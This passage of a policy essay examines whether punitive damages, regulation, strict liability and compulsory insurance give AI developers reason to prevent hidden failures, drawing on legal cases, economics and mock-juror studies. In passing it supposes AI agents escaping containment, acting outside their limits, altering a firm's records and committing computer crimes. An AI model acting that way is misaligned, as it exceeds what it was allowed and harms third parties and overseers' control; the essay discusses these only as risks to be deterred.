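People who were only endangered by a near miss are in an even weaker position. In the Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had put misleading alerts in consumers' files that marked them as possible terrorists. According to Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021), the bureau had sent the reports of 1,853 class members to other businesses, and the Court let those people sue. It turned away the other 6,332 because a risk of future harm does not by itself entitle anyone to seek damages in federal court. The Court left an exception for people already harmed in some other way by their exposure to the risk. State courts have their own rules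 on who may sue, but a negligence claim there also normally requires an actual injury. Residents would therefore normally have no claim for damages if an escaped model could have shut down their city's electricity but did not.

The next obstacle is the cost of a lawsuit. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings, so they turn down cases that would bring in too little. *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System* (Shepherd, 2014) surveyed lawyers for medical malpractice victims. More than three quarters of them rejected over 90 percent of the cases they screened. Over half would not take a case worth less than $250,000 even if they were almost certain to win, and most wanted at least $500,000 when the outcome was less certain. A Pennsylvania lawyer quoted by ProPublica turned down clearly meritorious cases "all the time" because they were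 "just not worth enough money".

AI cases also need costly experts, so lawyers seem likely to set similar thresholds. Even with punitive damages at nine times its loss, the small firm that spent $20,000 cleaning up after an escaped model would win $200,000 in total, which is too little for most of the lawyers in Shepherd's survey. The firm could pay a lawyer by the hour, but few firms would do so to recover $20,000.

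Lawyers can spread the cost of litigation when many people suffer the same kind of harm. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits against the company on October 14, after a dozen earlier ones. Many of the earlier suits are now part of one coordinated proceeding in California. Lawyers can reuse research and experts from one case in the next, which they can't do for a one-off escape. A class action can also spread the cost when many users each suffer a small loss, but someone must first notice the loss. In the same week, a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

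A plaintiff with a lawyer then has to persuade a judge that the claim is legally valid and that there is enough evidence for a jury. Ramakrishnan expects this to be manageable when a model's behaviour is egregious, such as when a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide. But he warns that expert witnesses may be hard to find, because many independent testers of frontier models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and need their permission to keep testing. Expert evidence probably matters more in a case about a failed test environment than in one about a chatbot, because jurors can read a chat log for themselves.

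Finally, the plaintiff must show more than carelessness to win punitive damages. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that internal safety reports and risk analyses are admissible as evidence of what a company knew. If managers read repeated warnings about distressed teenagers and did nothing, those documents could support punitive damages. If an agent escapes during a safety test, similar documents might show that staff were looking for the danger, and jurors may be more forgiving.

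The table shows where each of the five example failures is most likely to drop out.

| Failure | Most likely to drop out at | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance crash | Resented conduct | The victim can usually sue, but must prove recklessness to win punitive damages |
| Chatbot's part in a self-harm death | Early motions or resented conduct | The developer can dispute that the chatbot caused the death or that managers knew of the risk |
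| Help to a weapon-maker | Noticing or tracing | Nobody is hurt before an attack, and the attacker hides the help |
| Agent acting outside its limits | Recognised loss or finding a lawyer | Access without damage gives no claim, and small clean-up costs do not pay for a suit |
| Slow harm spread over many users | Noticing or finding a lawyer | Each user loses little and may not know it |

The two most visible failures can reach the last stage, but the other three usually don't get that far, so a developer's expected liability for those three is small compared with the harm they can do.

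### How rewards for one task affect another

Whether unequal damages reduce attention to hidden dangers depends on how work on one problem affects work on another, which economists have studied mostly in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

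The model shows when each side is right. Task 1, teaching basic skills, is measurable. Task 2, teaching higher-level thinking, is not. If the worker does some of both, the best reward for each unit of measured performance is:

reward = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

- B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of slightly more effort on each task.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it.
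- C₁₂ measures how effort on one task changes the burden of the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for the same time or attention, and negative when work on one makes the other easier.
- r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of chance in the measurement. Both reduce the reward, because a worker dislikes pay that depends on luck.

The numerator of the formula is the benefit of an extra unit of measured work minus the benefit of the unmeasured work it displaces. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If the displaced work is worth more than the extra measured work, the employer should not reward the measured task at all, even though it is useful.

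For an AI developer, the measured task is preventing failures that lead to lawsuits, the unmeasured task is preventing hidden ones, and damages take the place of pay. Suppose an extra month of an engineer's work on how a chatbot responds to distress prevents $1 million of harm but takes half a month from work on containing agents. If a full month of containment work would prevent $4 million of harm, the net loss is $1 million, and a stronger incentive to work on the chatbot makes matters worse. Suppose instead that the chatbot work takes no time from containment and produces monitoring tools worth a quarter of a month to the containment team. The net benefit is then $2 million, and a stronger incentive helps with both dangers.

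The model assumes that workers do some of the unmeasured task without being paid for it, as many teachers do. Otherwise, rewards for the measured task would have nothing to displace. The assumption is plausible for AI developers, since some of their staff took the job because they worry about catastrophic risk, and some executives share the worry. Lawsuits over visible harm give these companies a financial reason to move people from work on catastrophic risk to work on preventing visible harm.

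Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a homeowner who hires a builder. The contract can set a bonus for finishing on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the homeowner should pay a flat fee, because any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to neglect everything else. Applied literally to AI, this would mean no damages for visible failures. But preventing a teenager's death is valuable whether or not the developer also contains its agents, and no jury can lower one family's award to free engineers for other work. Weil's proposed elasticities would be a less drastic correction, since they would put the largest punitive damages on injuries where work on one task also helps with the other.

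Under the model, employers should also give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the first cannot distract the second. A developer could adopt this remedy on its own by giving its containment team a separate budget that no chatbot lawsuit affects. Teams may still compete for computing power, and a promised share helps only if the company delivers it. The state complaints against OpenAI that Bernard and Hendrix describe cite the company's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

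### Two failures compared

The invented example below quantifies the imbalance. Each failure will happen once unless the developer prevents it, and a court that finds the developer liable always awards punitive damages. The visible failure has a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of 4.7, close to that in the 2025 verdict against Tesla over a driver-assistance crash. The hidden failure has a ratio of nine, about the most that courts usually allow.

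| | Visible failure | Hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Chance of liability | 90% | 1% |
| Punitive ratio | 4.7 | 9 |
| Total damages if liable | $57 million | $10 billion |
| Expected liability | $51.3 million | $100 million |
| Expected liability per dollar of harm | $5.13 | $0.10 |

The developer expects to pay about five times the harm for the visible failure and a tenth of the harm for the hidden one. The multiplier rule would make the expected payment equal the harm in both cases, with punitive ratios of about 0.11 for the visible failure and 99 for the hidden one. But the developer still expects to pay more in total for the hidden failure, so it will not necessarily ignore it. Where it directs its safety work depends on how much each dollar achieves against each failure.

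Suppose $10 million would either halve the chance of the visible failure or cut the chance of the hidden one by a fifth. Work on the visible failure saves the developer about $26 million in expected damages and prevents $5 million of expected harm. Work on the hidden failure saves it $20 million and prevents $200 million of harm. If the developer has only $10 million to spend and cares only about its own costs, it will work on the visible failure and prevent one fortieth of the harm it could have.

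This imbalance would exist, and be larger, without punitive damages. If the developer owed only compensation, it would expect to pay 90 cents per dollar of visible harm and one cent per dollar of hidden harm. The punitive awards in the table reduce that ratio from 90 to one to about 51 to one, because the hidden failure has the higher punitive ratio. For a company that cares only about money and has a fixed budget, these awards slightly strengthen the case for work on the hidden failure.

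The result is different if managers have other reasons to care about the hidden failure. Suppose the company will spend its $10 million on safety in any case, and its managers would give up to $4 million in savings to work on preventing the hidden failure. With compensation alone, the visible project saves only $2.5 million more than the hidden one, so they choose the hidden project. With punitive damages, the difference grows to about $5.7 million, and they switch to the visible one. The awards have then displaced work that the company would have done willingly, as in the teachers' case.

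A ratio of nine is also a high estimate for the hidden failure, because with $1 billion in compensation a court might well allow only one to one. The developer would then expect to pay two cents per dollar of hidden harm, or one cent if the plaintiff cannot prove recklessness and so receives no punitive damages. In either case, punitive damages make the imbalance worse than compensation alone would, even for a company that thinks only of money. For such a company, the effect depends on whether courts punish visible failures at a higher ratio than hidden ones.

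### Replies

The example also supports a good reply to this argument, which is that when the safety budget can grow, punitive damages can give a developer reason to fund work on hidden failures without taking money from work on visible ones. Each project saves the developer more than the $10 million it costs, so a company that can raise another $10 million will do both. With compensation alone, the projects would save only $4.5 million and $2 million, and the developer would have no financial reason to do either.

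Frontier developers and their partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, so money probably doesn't limit their safety work. Skilled researchers and time before a release are harder to get. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that falling behind competitors is the most pressing threat to many AI companies' survival, while very large liabilities are rare and uncertain. Such a company might readily hire more engineers but refuse to delay a model by three months, and addressing some hidden dangers may require that delay.

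Another reply is that lawsuits over visible harm expose other dangers. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents, a plaintiff may find warnings about risks that never hurt her. A developer that expects this has reason to act on those warnings. But discovery is limited to what is relevant to the claims, so a suit over a teenager's death may never uncover the records of a containment test. Many cases also settle before the documents become public.

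The October 2026 complaints by eight state attorneys general give this reply some support. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and most of their examples are visible harms such as suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice. But they also warn of agents committing computer crimes, citing the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states relied on OpenAI's own admissions about the incident, so discovery did not reveal it. State suits also usually lead to civil penalties and court orders rather than punitive damages. The complaints show that lawyers will add a hidden danger to a case about visible harm once they know of it, so developers' willingness to disclose such dangers matters even more.

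The broadest reply is that fear of a large verdict makes a company more careful in general. Directors cannot predict which failure will lead to the next lawsuit, so they may pay for precautions that help with many kinds of failure, such as better records of what agents do, or a safety team with the power to stop a release. In medicine, however, Shepherd reports that most studies find no effect of malpractice liability on doctors' behavior, and attributes this partly to how few victims are compensated. But insurance usually pays doctors' damages, so a developer that pays its own may respond more strongly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little sign so far of such a response to catastrophic risks, though, and describes the companies' approach as "we'll deal with it when we get there".

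Legislatures could try to broaden the incentive. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages, beyond compensation, when a developer loses a case and failed to have independent experts investigate the kind of risk that caused the injury. This would have a limited effect on hidden failures, because a plaintiff whose son died after talking to a chatbot could collect the extra damages only if the developer had not had that kind of harm investigated. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough.

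### The facts that would decide it

Whether punitive damages pull effort away from hidden failures depends on several facts that the model cannot supply:

- Do jurors and judges set higher punitive ratios for visible failures than for hidden ones that could do more harm?
- When a developer loses a case or expects to, does it add people, computing power and testing time, or move them from other safety work?
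- Do the cheapest remedies for visible failures also reduce hidden danger?
- How much work on hidden danger would developers do without any threat of damages, and do lawsuits displace it?
- How often do suits over visible harm expose other dangers, and do developers then fix them?

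## The case for regulation, strict liability and insurance instead

A regulator can require a precaution before anyone is harmed, and an insurer charges for a risk every year whether or not anyone sues. If hidden failures rarely lead to punitive awards, regulation and insurance might be the main way to prevent them, with punitive damages reserved for outrageous conduct that does reach a jury. This argument starts from the economist Steven Shavell's comparison of lawsuits and rules, made fifteen years before he and Polinsky defended the multiplier rule.

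### Four tests for choosing between lawsuits and rules

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that four factors determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing the harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. He thought existing law was broadly sensible by these tests because it leaves ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulates serious hazards to health and the environment.

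Liability usually has the advantage when it comes to knowledge, because a frontier developer has the model, the test results and the logs, while an official sees only what the developer hands over. An official who writes one rule for every company will ask too much of the safe ones and too little of the dangerous ones. But *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) showed that a uniform rule causes only small errors when companies pose similar risks. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could also write separate requirements for each. Shavell also considered the case where the authority knows something the companies do not. A government might have intelligence about people trying to build weapons, or incident reports from every developer.

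Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, pointed out that lawsuits use what victims observe, and that regulation has the advantage when it takes an official investigation to find out what happened. For example, a firm may not know that an AI agent has altered its records.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when the damage from a catastrophe would exceed the developer's assets, because a company must meet a pre-release rule regardless of what it owns. It also has an advantage when the developer is likely to escape suit, as when its AI helps someone make a weapon or causes slow harm spread over many users.

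Regulation and liability are closer on administrative cost. Courts cost money only when harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. But Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for each dollar a victim receives. Inspecting the few frontier developers would be cheap relative to the harm they could do, but inspecting the thousands of firms that build products on their models would not be.

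### How wrong a regulator can afford to be

Shavell's model gives an exact trade-off between the first and third tests. A developer that pays for only one in ten of the harms it causes takes the same care as if it paid for all of them and each were a tenth as large. A regulator who underestimates the harm tenfold requires that same level of care. Regulation therefore does better than liability when the regulator underestimates the harm by a smaller factor than the chance of escaping suit reduces what the developer expects to pay.

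In the invented example below, a failure would cause $10 billion of harm. Its probability is one divided by the developer's spending on prevention in millions of dollars, so spending $10 million leaves a one in ten chance of failure, and spending $100 million leaves a one in a hundred chance. The developer can pay whatever a court orders.

| | Spending on prevention | Chance of failure | Spending plus expected harm |
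|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | $100 million | 1% | $200 million |
| Compensation only, 90% chance of liability | $95 million | 1.05% | $200 million |
| Compensation only, 1% chance of liability | $10 million | 10% | $1,010 million |
| The same, with punitive damages at nine to one | $32 million | 3.2% | $348 million |
| Regulator who underestimates the harm fourfold | $50 million | 2% | $250 million |
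| Regulator who underestimates the harm tenfold | $32 million | 3.2% | $348 million |

Ordinary damages already work almost perfectly for the visible failure in the second row, and a regulator who misjudged the harm by much would do worse. Punitive damages at the usual constitutional limit close most of the gap for the hidden failure, but a regulator would have to misjudge the harm by a factor of ten to do as badly. The punitive award also works only if the plaintiff can prove recklessness and the developer can pay $100 billion, while regulation requires neither.

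Informed people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of ten, so a tenfold error is easy to make. The example therefore shows how accurate regulators' estimates have to be, but it doesn't show that regulators will do better.

Shavell usually recommends combining regulation and liability. If companies must meet a standard and also remain liable, the riskier ones will go beyond the standard to avoid damages, so officials can set it lower than they would under regulation alone. But if the chance of suit or the companies' assets are low enough, liability won't lead any of them to exceed the standard. This may well be true when an AI helps someone make a weapon.

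### Whether product lawsuits are worth their cost

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, extended this scepticism to ordinary product suits, where the obstacles to suing are much smaller. Companies already lose customers when their products hurt people, and regulators already impose safety rules, so the safety benefit of lawsuits is only what they add to these pressures. For widely sold products such as cars and drugs, Polinsky and Shavell thought this extra safety was often too small to justify the legal costs.

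Their evidence came from small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine. Aircraft makers' spending on liability and legal defence grew about ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s, but no fall in the rate of fatal accidents could be linked to the increase. Studies of cars and the vaccine also found no measurable gain in safety.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that a few studies using rough data cannot justify abandoning a body of law. They argued that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products, since customers want a plane that stays in the air and safety requires the same thing. The study of cars had concluded that liability contributed to most of the safety improvements it examined. They also cited interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms said that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation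 did, although the interviewers found that the courts often gave firms no clear direction. Markets also react late, as when defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres had probably caused several hundred deaths before they were recalled.

In a rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) denied having proposed to end liability for all widely sold products. They added that their critics had ignored the costs of product liability and had cited no study showing that it had reduced accident rates. They compared compensation through the courts to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn.

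Both sides have a point, because the studies show no sign of a large benefit but are too crude to rule out a modest one, and none of them isolates punitive damages. The sceptics' argument is weakest for the most dangerous AI failures. It depends on strong regulation, which frontier AI does not yet have, and on customers who leave when a product hurts them. Polinsky and Shavell accepted that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill. The victims of an escaped agent or an AI-assisted weapon would mostly be strangers. The developer would lose few sales by harming them, so something other than the market has to make it pay for their losses.

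### Strict liability and the decision to deploy

Under a negligence rule, a company is liable only if it was not careful enough, so a careful company can impose a large risk on others without paying for it. Suppose that releasing a system would earn a developer $50 million, and that reasonable precautions cost $10 million but still leave $60 million of expected harm to other people. Under negligence, the developer takes the precautions, owes nothing for the harm and makes $40 million, while society as a whole loses $20 million. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose that $20 million itself, so it would not release the system.

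Shavell says the same flaw affects anything courts find hard to include in their standard of care, such as research and development. A jury that can check whether a company ran the usual tests can hardly judge whether it should have spent two more years inventing better ones. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to do that research without any finding of recklessness. It is therefore a better fit than punitive damages for a danger that nobody yet knows how to remove, although it still requires a plaintiff and a solvent defendant.

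### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes insurance as an answer to the second problem. It suggests special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat, or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable for these events. It would also be the only party liable, so victims would claim against it and not against the businesses using its model. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to carry insurance for it.

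Trout argues that a liability cap set well above a company's assets, and backed by insurance, would increase what victims can collect, because every company's liability is already limited in practice to what it owns. Without a cap, insurers would charge prohibitive premiums or refuse cover. He suspects that a limit much above $200 billion would lead developers to build less rather than take more care.

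The cap has to be high enough to make safeguards worth buying. The developer in the earlier example, with $10 billion in assets and a 1 percent yearly risk of a $100 billion catastrophe, had no financial reason to buy a $300 million safeguard. If the law made it insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the safeguard and nothing with it, so it would buy the safeguard. With a cap of $20 billion, the premium without the safeguard would be only $200 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. The cap would have to exceed $30 billion to change that. The insurer also has to be able to check that the safeguard works. If it charges the same premium either way, the developer has less reason for care than it had without insurance, because its own $10 billion is no longer at stake.

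Trout also expects insurance to correct a bias. The companies that get furthest ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay for a remote risk they would otherwise discount. Because his definition covers events that could easily have been catastrophic, an insurer would also have grounds to raise the premium after a near miss, even if the victim lost little.

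His precedent is American nuclear power. A pool called American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on liability cover for the plants, and its engineers inspect them regularly. Accidents are too rare for ordinary statistics, so nuclear insurers work out how a failure might happen and price that risk. The plants also have a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures, which requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body. The institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by showing the utility's board and the federal regulator warnings they had not heeded.

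In that episode, people lost their jobs over a danger that had not yet caused a disaster, which rarely happens through a lawsuit. But the institute could take its warnings to a federal regulator. Trout lists the constant threat of regulatory action among the reasons self-regulation worked, along with peer pressure and the plants' shared dependence on public trust. Frontier AI developers face a much weaker threat of regulatory action. Engineers also understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how advanced AI systems might fail.

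### When insurers reduce risk

Insurers do not always make their customers safer. They have sometimes underpriced risks to win market share, and have even encouraged box-checking or hiding information. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which Trout published while working for an AI insurance company, tries to identify when the benefits of insurance outweigh the reduction in care among those insured.

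He answers that two conditions must hold. First, there must be a problem for the insurer to correct, such as a company that could not pay for the harm it might do, or founders who are too optimistic. The potential for correction is largest for catastrophes that strike outsiders and small for minor accidents to customers, where the market already punishes the company. Second, the insurer must have the means and the motive to reduce losses. Competition can remove the motive, because an insurer that pays for safety research or lobbies for stricter rules also helps its rivals, and one that makes tiresome demands loses customers to them.

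Trout therefore favours a narrow mandate under which a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover a few large developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He would not let a developer meet the mandate with a pure captive, an insurer it owns, because the premiums would never leave the group. He thinks none of this will happen unless governments require it. He considers a broad mandate covering everyday AI harm the worse intervention, and it would focus insurers on the claims they see most often.

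### Whether insurance can pay punitive damages

Whether a company can insure against punitive damages depends on the state, and Shavell notes that American law sometimes forbids it. The effect of such insurance on deterrence depends on the size of the award and on what the insurer can observe, although the usual worry is that an insured company no longer bears the punishment.

An uninsured developer with $10 billion and a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion punitive award expects to lose $50 million, and halving the risk saves it $25 million. An insurer that can see the developer's precautions would charge $50 million and cut the premium to $25 million when the risk halved, which preserves the incentive. If the insurer can't see them, it would charge $50 million regardless, and the incentive would disappear. In that case, a ban on insurance protects deterrence.

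If the award is instead $50 billion, a developer without insurance can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its expected loss is $100 million. A fair premium for the whole award would be $500 million. In this case a ban on insurance weakens deterrence, provided the insurer can judge the developer's precautions. The law would have to make this cover compulsory, because no company would voluntarily buy insurance that mostly benefits people it could not otherwise have paid.

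Weil's scheme combines large punitive awards with compulsory insurance, so it would need an exception wherever state law forbids insuring punitive damages. Trout's avoids this problem because it relies on premiums rather than awards to deter.

### The state as insurer of last resort

No private insurer can cover a loss that would bankrupt the whole insurance industry. For such risks, Trout proposes that the government insure developers and charge a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power. The United States has charged nuclear operators fees of this kind, but it set them at a fixed rate per unit of each plant's maximum power output, so an owner could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

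To price risk more finely, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, about the chance of particular disasters. Each respondent would give an estimate and predict what the others would say. Under this method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents would earn the most for answers that turned out more common than people had predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most others to be honest then does best by being honest too. Developers would still gain from lower fees, so the government could leave out a company's own answers when calculating its fee. The fees would fund safety research, with public funds adding more to projects that several developers supported.

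The fee is in effect a tax on risk, and it would cover a system that produces no near miss before a catastrophe, which is where Weil's proposal fails. It is also consistent with Shavell (2011), who concluded in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that courts should apply liability in full and that a tax should only "take up the slack" where victims might not sue. For hidden catastrophes, liability would leave nearly all of the risk for the tax to cover.

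The survey is the weak point, because rewarding honest answers does not make them accurate, and experts who share a blind spot will agree with one another even when they are wrong. A developer might also find it cheaper to improve its reputation among the experts than to improve its containment. Still, the fee would apply to every large training run even if the estimate behind it were poor, whereas a jury, which can also estimate poorly, acts only after someone has sued.

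### What the law requires so far

As of early December 2026, American law on frontier AI relies mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, from the trade publication The Paypers (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent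 audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The most far-reaching proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Transformer (2026), a publication on AI policy, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also create a regulator able to block dangerous models, although most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The liability would help third parties, whom the market does not protect, and the evaluators could look for dangers that no victim has noticed.

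The state laws focus more on making failures visible than on dictating precautions. This helps every other instrument, since an incident report can prompt an inspection, a higher premium or a lawsuit. But those consequences also give developers a reason not to report failures. A company that fears a large damages claim might prefer to risk a $1 million fine, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest developer covered in New York. Whistleblowers and auditors make it riskier to hide a failure.

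### Regulators also follow visible harm

Fines this small are the most obvious weakness of the case for regulation. American juries have made dozens of punitive awards at least a hundred times as large as New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation. Goldberg and Zipursky add that regulatory penalties tend not to match the losses a violation causes, whereas damages do in principle. A legislature could set larger fines or let the regulator stop a release, which would cost a developer far more than New York's fine.

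A regulator's attention is harder to direct by statute. Even Polinsky and Shavell, who think well of safety rules, concede that officials have limited knowledge and budgets and that the companies they oversee may capture them. They also expect regulation to work best for widely sold products, partly because many users report problems. By that reasoning, an AI regulator would hear a lot about chatbots and very little about containment, the same bias that affects lawsuits. News coverage would strengthen this bias because, as Goldberg and Zipursky observe, reports of injuries lead to both litigation and regulation.

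Inspectors can at least look for a danger that nobody has complained about. Whether they find it depends on their skill and on what the developer lets them see.

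## Whether jurors punish danger or what angers them

Punitive damages correct a developer's incentives only if juries award more for failures that are more dangerous or harder to catch. To test whether juries do this, researchers have given invented cases to people eligible for jury service, called mock jurors, and changed one fact at a time. Most of the experiments date from the 1990s and concern cars, drugs and hospitals, though a few recent ones involve AI.

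### The chance of being caught

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999) ran the most direct test in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, giving three personal injury cases to 699 people in Phoenix, Arizona. In one case, a five-year-old swallowed most of a bottle of allergy pills. The maker had labelled the cap childproof, although it did not meet the federal rules for that label. The victim's compensation was always $200,000 and the company's annual profit about $150 million. The researchers varied only whether a company ends up paying for such injuries one time in five, one in ten or one in 100. They explained why so many victims get nothing, and told participants that punitive damages are meant to deter as well as punish.

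Under the multiplier rule, the awards should have risen steeply as the chance of payment fell.

| Chance that the company pays | Punitive damages under the multiplier rule | Typical award by the mock jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1,012,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.8 million | $973,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $19.8 million | $894,000 |

The differences between the jurors' awards are small enough to be due to chance. The typical award is an average that limits the influence of a few enormous awards. The jurors came close to the right sum when the company was fairly easy to catch, but awarded less than a twentieth of the right sum when the company was very hard to catch.

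Jurors seem to punish visible and hidden failures alike, so the imbalance remains. If juries add punitive damages of four times compensation in both cases, the developer in the earlier comparison still expects to pay 90 times as much per dollar of visible harm as per dollar of hidden harm.

The jurors may have cared about deterrence without seeing how the chance of detection mattered. To test this, the researchers questioned 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year courses teach deterrence theory. In one question, a judge cancelled a punitive award against a grotesquely reckless employer because the injured worker was certain to receive full compensation anyway. The judge was right under the multiplier rule, but 71 of the 84 students disagreed with him. Three quarters also rejected higher tax penalties in a state with fewer tax inspectors. Neither question quite matches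 a hidden AI failure, where a court would have to raise an award because the company was hard to catch. The students might have objected less to raising an award than to cancelling one against a reckless employer.

Instructing jurors in the rule may not help much. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, the economist Viscusi gave 353 people a formula for punitive damages and asked them to apply it to a series of cases. Few reached the correct figure, and people abandoned the formula because of numbers suggested by the plaintiff's lawyer or by news of similar awards. Weil's formula would be even harder to apply because its inputs include the probability of a catastrophe.

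### Penalties that make safety worse

Jurors may ignore what a penalty achieves as well as the chance of detection. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov (1993), whose work Schkade and colleagues summarize, asked people to set penalties in cases about harmful vaccines and birth control pills. In one version, a higher penalty would make companies try harder to produce safe products. In another, it would make the company likely to withdraw the product, leaving less safe ones on the market. Most people set the same penalty in both versions, and so did most of a group of judges. When the penalty was secret and the company was insured and about to close, the penalty could not affect anyone's behaviour, but people still did not reduce it.

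A related experiment on hazardous waste comes closer to the choice facing an AI developer. Participants preferred making a company clean up its own waste, even if that waste threatened nobody, to spending the same money on far more dangerous waste left by a company that no longer existed. A juror who likewise wanted the wrongdoer to make up for its own wrong would probably not lower an award over a chatbot death after learning that the developer would fund it by taking engineers off work to contain AI agents.

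### How anger becomes a sum of money

*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade 1997) and *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein 1998) describe an experiment with 899 people on what jurors respond to. People from different groups largely agreed when they rated, from 0 to 6, how outrageous a company's conduct was and how severely it deserved punishment. Their dollar awards were much more erratic. A dollar scale has no upper limit, so one juror who rates some conduct a 5 may award $500,000 and another who gives the same rating may award $50 million.

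The researchers explain awards in three steps. Jurors first feel outrage at the conduct, largely regardless of how much harm it caused. How severely they want to punish depends on that outrage and on how badly the plaintiff was hurt. The dollar figure then depends on how severely they want to punish and on the size of the company, because a sum that would ruin a small firm looks trivial for a large one.

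If this is right, a near miss could make jurors as angry as a disaster would, but the award would still be smaller because the plaintiff suffered little. Risk & Insurance's *Jury Attitudes Shift as Small Businesses Face Same Nuclear Verdict Risk* (2025) reports a recent study by Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, which also found that the severity of the injury drives multimillion-dollar awards. Unlike the earlier experiment, the study found that company size does not.

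### Companies that weighed lives against costs

Mock jurors also respond strongly to how a company reached its decision. In experiments that Viscusi (2015) reviews in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, almost 700 people considered a carmaker that had not spent $40 million ($400 a car) on a better electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths. Different groups read different accounts of why.

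| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis and thought the risk insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Weighed the cost against deaths valued at $800,000 each | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Weighed the cost against deaths valued at $3 million each, the regulator's own figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Ignored an analysis by a staff engineer | 89% | $3 million |
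| Weighed the cost, and showed that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The danger was the same in every version, but the company that valued lives as highly as the government did faced a median award ten times that of the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suspects that jurors took the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. The cost of safety mattered much less. When he cut the cost of the precaution the company had skipped from $4 million to $1 million per life saved, which made the company's choice far harder to defend, the median award against the company that had done no analysis stayed at $1 million.

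MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts these findings for the sake of argument but questions whether they show that jurors made a mistake. The jurors may have understood the calculation and objected to a company trading its customers' lives for money. That would be a disagreement about values, which instruction in economics would not settle.

For an AI developer, the equivalent document would be a memo concluding that a three-month delay costs more than the harm it is likely to prevent. A developer that never estimated the harm might be punished less. More encouragingly, the last row of the table shows that a company that could show a record of acting on its analyses did no worse than one that had never made any.

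### Judging a risk after the accident

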